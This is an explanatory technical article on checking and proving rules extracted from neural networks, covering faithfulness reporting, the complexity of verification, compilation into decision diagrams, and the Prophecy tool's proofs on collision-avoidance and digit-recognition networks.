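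There is no such guarantee for language models. Yavuz gave three of them questions that need two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activities of 12 chosen hidden units from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it on their own. Yavuz measured preference by the scores the models gave the two answers, and did not check the separate subsets by having the models write out a reply.

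### What a paper should report

A paper that calls its reading faithful should state:

- whether the rules describe the trained network or a pruned, rounded or retrained version
- which inputs the claim covers, and whether the output test tried all of them
- how often the rules repeat the network's mistakes
- how well each hidden unit matches its condition, how often all of them match together, and whether the test was single-step or cumulative
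- which units the researchers forced, how often and to what values, including units that the rules omit
- a confidence interval for every score that comes from a sample
- which other readings they tried, and whether any of them passed the same tests

For n tests, a standard formula that Asiaee uses gives a 95% confidence interval with a margin of √(ln 40 / (2n)), so a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 tests. The formula applies only if the researcher fixes n in advance, not if they keep checking and stop when the score looks good. Asiaee recommends intervals that allow for repeated checking, and a data-adaptive version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments.

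Alternative readings matter most when someone will act on the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers explanations that a company files with a regulator. It varies seven choices in the analysis and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The filed explanation can therefore depend on choices that another analyst might reasonably make differently.

Published work on rule extraction usually measures only whether the rules' outputs agree with the network's on a sample. The framework Andrews, Diederich and Tickle set out in 1995 helps explain why. Its four criteria are fidelity, accuracy, consistency between training sessions, and comprehensibility, and none of them involves comparing a rule with a hidden unit. The published comparisons of ECLAIRE, DeepRED and NeuroLogic on telescope data likewise report fidelity, accuracy and the number of rules.

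Studies that look inside networks also have gaps. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared rules with units but ran only the single-step test. Palumbo and colleagues note the same omission in Nanda and colleagues' well-known study of a network that does modular addition. They add that tests based on swapping activities tend not to compare internal states directly. Sovrano and colleagues measure whether a channel's effect is concentrated in the cases a rule picks out, but not whether its activity is. Méloux and colleagues found no paper on circuits that states uniqueness as an assumption, although many refer to "the circuit" for a task as if there were only one.

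*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* comes closer to full reporting. Its rules have to match the model's probabilities, accuracy and individual answers on new data, averaged over 49 datasets. They also have to keep matching after an intervention that preserves only the components they name. This excludes rules that fit the outputs while the model relies on something else.

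## Can a reading be proved correct, and at what cost?

Testing a reading on a sample of inputs can miss rare errors, and testing it on every input is usually impossible. The Mushroom data, with 111 yes-or-no inputs, allow 2¹¹¹, or about 2.6 × 10³³, combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 80 million billion years. A proof therefore has to cover all the cases without checking them one by one.

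### Two sums are enough for one unit

Proving a reading correct can be easy for a single step unit. For Z, two sums are enough to prove the rule "at least 2 of A, C, F". The weakest case that should fire gives 12.2, which is above the threshold of 10.9, and the strongest case that should not fire gives 10.5, which is below it.

The same check determines whether any N-of-M rule exactly matches a step unit, even when the unit is connected to all 228 inputs of the promoter network. If the rule for every unit in a network of step units passes, the complete reading is exact, because each layer's rules produce the same values as its units and errors cannot build up.

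Even with exact rules for each unit, it takes more work to answer questions about the whole network, such as whether its output can ever be 1. One approach, as in Thrun's validity interval analysis, is to pass each unit's lowest and highest possible values to the next layer. Simple ranges lose information, however. In the small XOR network with step units, for example, unit 2 is never on without unit 1, but the ranges show only that each unit can be 0 or 1, so they don't rule out that combination. Any rule confirmed using ranges is therefore true, but the method can miss some true rules.

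### Three questions about a set of rules

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm defines a rule as a statement of the form

φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))

Whenever the input x meets condition φ, the network's output N(x) must meet condition ψ. A full account of Z therefore needs two rules, one for "at least 2 of A, C, F" and one for "fewer than 2".

The conditions can be ranges for single inputs, inequalities over weighted sums, or N-of-M combinations of these. Wurm also considers monotonicity rules, such as "raising the applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal". The networks are either ReLU or Boolean. A Boolean network takes only 0s and 1s, uses step activations, and has weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. Z does not meet these restrictions, but a unit that does, with weights of 1 on A, C and F and a bias of −1, gives the same answers.

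Wurm asks whether the rules hold for a given network, whether they are consistent (some network obeys them all), and whether they are exhaustive (they allow at most one output for each input). The table gives the results for ReLU networks.

| Question | Range, weighted-sum and N-of-M rules | Monotonicity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules hold for this network? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
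| Are they consistent? | co-NP-hard | Always yes |
| Are they exhaustive? | co-NP-hard | Always no |

The last two answers for monotonicity rules are trivial because a network with a constant output satisfies every such rule. Checking whether rules hold is co-NP-complete for Boolean networks too.

Wurm also proves that if a finite set of range, weighted-sum and N-of-M rules is both consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network's output must be constant. A rule such as "if x is between 1 and 2, the output is between 3 and 4" restricts the output without fixing it, and adding more rules of the same kind only narrows the range. This limit applies to numerical outputs over a continuous range of inputs. It does not prevent a complete set of rules for predicting which class the network chooses, or for a network whose inputs are all 0 or 1.

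### What co-NP-completeness means

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. When the question is whether a rule holds for a network, the proof of a "no" is a counterexample, an input that anyone can run through the network to see the rule fail. A "yes" answer may have no such short proof, because the proof has to exclude every possible counterexample.

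A reading of a ReLU network can be proved correct even though the network has infinitely many possible inputs. Once we specify which ReLUs are on and which are off, each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the inputs. Standard programs can then quickly solve linear inequalities to find any input that fits the pattern and breaks the rule. Checking every pattern is difficult because the number of patterns can double with each added unit.

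A problem is co-NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP, and co-NP-complete if it is also in co-NP. A fast method for one co-NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in co-NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

To show that checking is hard, Wurm turns any logical formula of a standard type into a ReLU network whose output can reach 1 only if the formula can be true. The short rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the formula can never be true, and deciding this is co-NP-complete. For Boolean networks, Wurm instead puts the formula in the rule's condition, which shows only that complicated rules are hard to check. But a Boolean network can also encode the formula, and then even the short rule "the output is always 0" is just as hard to check.

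These results concern the worst case over all networks, so they do not rule out a quick check for a particular trained network or for a class of networks with a helpful structure. They also do not rule out estimating an error rate from a sample, which is a different and easier task.

Finding the shortest set of rules is no easier than checking a given one. If a network never outputs 1, the shortest list of rules for "output 1" is empty, so a program that always found the shortest list would also determine whether the output can ever be 1. Later reviews credit Golea's *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996) with showing that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, and that learning them directly from data is too. NP is the counterpart of co-NP and contains problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs. Learning rules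 from the data instead of the network therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty in general.

### Compiling a network into a diagram

Another approach does most of the computation once, by translating the whole network into a form that makes later questions easy to answer. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) does this for networks with 0/1 inputs, step activations and weights that can be any real numbers.

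They start by turning each unit into an ordered binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no tests that always come in the same order. For Z, four tests are enough:

| Test | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is A true? | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Is C true? | Output 1 | Go to 4 |
| 3. Is C true? | Go to 4 | Output 0 |
| 4. Is F true? | Output 1 | Output 0 |

The light inputs do not appear in the diagram, so they cannot change Z's output. The diagram also makes it easy to count the cases in which Z outputs 1. Three routes lead to that output. The route through A and C leaves five inputs free and covers 32 cases. The other two routes each leave four inputs free and cover 16 cases, for a total of 64.

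Shi and colleagues then connect the units' diagrams into one large circuit, in the same way that the units themselves are connected. They rebuild this circuit, from the inputs upwards, as a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which is a more compact relative of the units' diagrams. In an SDD, parts joined by "and" share no inputs, and no two parts joined by "or" are true at the same time. A program can therefore count cases by multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or".

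The first step can already produce a very large diagram. A diagram for one unit with n inputs may need on the order of 2 to the power n/2 nodes, where each node is one test. If the weights are whole numbers, the size is at most proportional to nW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, because the diagram only has to record the running total and whole-number weights allow few different totals. For 256 inputs and weights between −99 and 99, the limit is on the order of 13 million nodes, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for the general formula.

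### What the diagrams revealed about digit classifiers

Shi and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to tell two handwritten digits apart in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained with logistic units, then replaced these with step units, so their proofs apply to the step version. They converted a network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy into an SDD with 5,900 nodes, which gives the network's exact output for all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

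Nobody could read 5,900 nodes as a rule, but a program can use them to answer questions. The time for each of these grows at most polynomially with the size of the diagram:

- How many images does the network classify as a 1?
- Among those images, how often is a particular pixel white?
- Does a particular pixel ever affect the answer, and if so, always in the same direction?

The second of these would otherwise require checking every image. The third is hard even for a single unit, because an input with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other inputs brings the sum close enough to the threshold. Input B matters to Z only if the other inputs add up to more than 9.8 but no more than 10.9, and no combination does.

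The researchers also looked for the smallest set of pixels that guarantees the network's classification of an image. For one image of a 0, the set contained three white pixels. With those three fixed, the network classifies the image as "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are. This rule is proved for the network, but it is a poor way to recognise a 0. The researchers used it to draw an image that looks like a 1 but is classified as "0".

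They then compared two networks with the same design that distinguish 1 from 2 but started from different random weights. They counted how many pixels someone would have to flip to change each network's answer.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Average flips needed, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
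| Most flips needed for any image | 27 | 13 |

The networks have similar accuracy, but the first is much harder to fool. Calculating the average over all images takes a long series of operations on the diagram. The computation required can grow exponentially, although it was manageable here.

In a separate test, Shi and colleagues rounded the weights of a single unit with all 256 pixels as inputs, then compiled it. Its accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. But the diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding makes compilation practical, but the diagram describes the rounded unit rather than the original.

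Later work has used compilation for other kinds of explanation. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) applies it to SHAP scores, which divide a prediction among the inputs by how much each contributes.

### Prophecy: fit a rule, then prove it

Prophecy proposes separate rules about a hidden layer and tries to prove them one at a time, rather than translating the whole network. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues introduced the method in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), although six years later Wurm reported knowing of no attempts to verify extracted rules.

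The program runs a dataset through the network and records whether each ReLU unit in a layer is on (above zero) or off. It fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from this pattern. Each branch that leads to a single answer becomes a candidate rule, such as "if units 3 and 8 are on and unit 5 is off, the answer is class 2". A verifier then searches for an input that matches the rule's pattern but gets a different answer. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the rule is proved.

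A small network from the 2019 paper shows why an on-or-off pattern can be enough. It has two inputs, and its first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The second layer computes ReLU(0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂) and ReLU(−0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂), and the network chooses class 1 if the first value is larger. If h₁ is on (positive) and h₂ is off (0), the first value is 0.5h₁, which is positive, and the second is 0, so the network must choose class 1. This short argument covers infinitely many inputs, a quarter of the plane, but not every input in class 1. When both units are on, the network can choose class 1, as for the input (1, 0), or class 2, as for (4, 3).

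### What Prophecy proved about collision avoidance

The main test in 2019 was a network from ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The network had six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. One pattern in the fifth layer predicted the answer "clear of conflict" and matched 109,417 of the 384,221 recorded inputs, or about 28%. The verifier, Reluplex, could not prove the rule in this form. Gopinath and colleagues strengthened the pattern by fixing more units, and the proof then took less than five minutes. In one use of the pattern, the proved version fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units, which made it hardly readable.

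They also proved 3,600 narrower rules that fixed units in the earlier layers too, and each proof took about a minute on average. To make these rules readable, they looked for boxes, meaning a range for each of the five input measurements, that lie entirely inside each rule's region. They list 20 boxes. In 18 of them, at least one measurement has a single value to the precision given, so the box takes up no share of the input space. Each of the other two covers roughly a millionth of it, if the measurements can vary over the full ranges that appear in the paper. The rules cover more than their boxes, but the paper gives their coverage only as a number of recorded inputs.

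However, proved patterns can speed up other proofs. To show that every input in some region A leads to the answer B, the researchers first proved that a hidden pattern leads to B and then that every input in A fits the pattern. One safety property took seven minutes to prove this way instead of 31. Reluplex had failed to prove another after 12 hours. The researchers divided that proof into many parts and ran them in parallel, and the longest part took two hours and ten minutes.

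### The 2025 version

In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present a complete tool that uses a newer verifier, Marabou, and also accepts conditions such as "unit 5 is above 2,202.6". They tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

A rule for the digit 5 took 15 seconds to prove. It matched 4,332 training images and covered 78% of the relevant test images. But its conditions apply to a layer of ten units, which appears to be the output layer, with one score for each digit. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other score except that for 9 to be below 1,800. If this is the output layer, those conditions already guarantee that 5 outscores eight of the nine other digits, and the verifier only had to prove that it also outscores 9, whose score may reach 2,664.

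A rule for the digit 2 was more informative, because it used the on-or-off states of units in the preceding 32-unit layer. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that the network ranks 2 above each digit from 4 to 9 when the rule applies. It ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, so the full rule remains unproved. The rule also matched only 917 training images, about 16% of those it was meant to cover.

The tool finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and of each unit in the chosen layer, among the training images that match the rule. Both results are also limited to inputs that stay within all these ranges, so an unusual image could satisfy the rule's conditions and still fall outside the proof.

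The tool can also learn rules from much larger models, but those rules are harder to trust. Gopinath and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when CLIP would classify cars and trucks correctly. One rule made no errors on the training images but was right only 67% of the time on new ones, so it is false and no verifier could prove it.

### Where a rule comes from and whether it is true

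Prophecy finds candidate rules by fitting a decision tree, and some of them are then proved. The proof does not depend on how a rule was found, but it establishes only a limited claim. For example, the collision-avoidance rule guarantees that a certain pattern leads to "clear of conflict". It gives no condition for any single unit in the pattern, and it cannot show that "clear of conflict" is the right advice.

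A rule read directly from the weights can be false. The reading "Z₁ or Z₂" for a unit fed by two copies of Z is exact if their activities are 0 or 1. With the same weights, it fails for ordinary logistic units, because their intermediate activities can make the unit fire when both conditions are false.

The two approaches work well together. An engineer can read a candidate rule from the weights, then give it to a verifier with the activation functions the network uses. If the rule is wrong, the counterexample often shows why. For the version of Z with light weights of 1.3, the counterexample would be an input with one heavy condition and all four light ones, the case missing from "at least 2 of A, C, F". Certified ReLU circuits don't need this search because each gate's formula comes with a proof, which holds only as long as nobody changes the weights.
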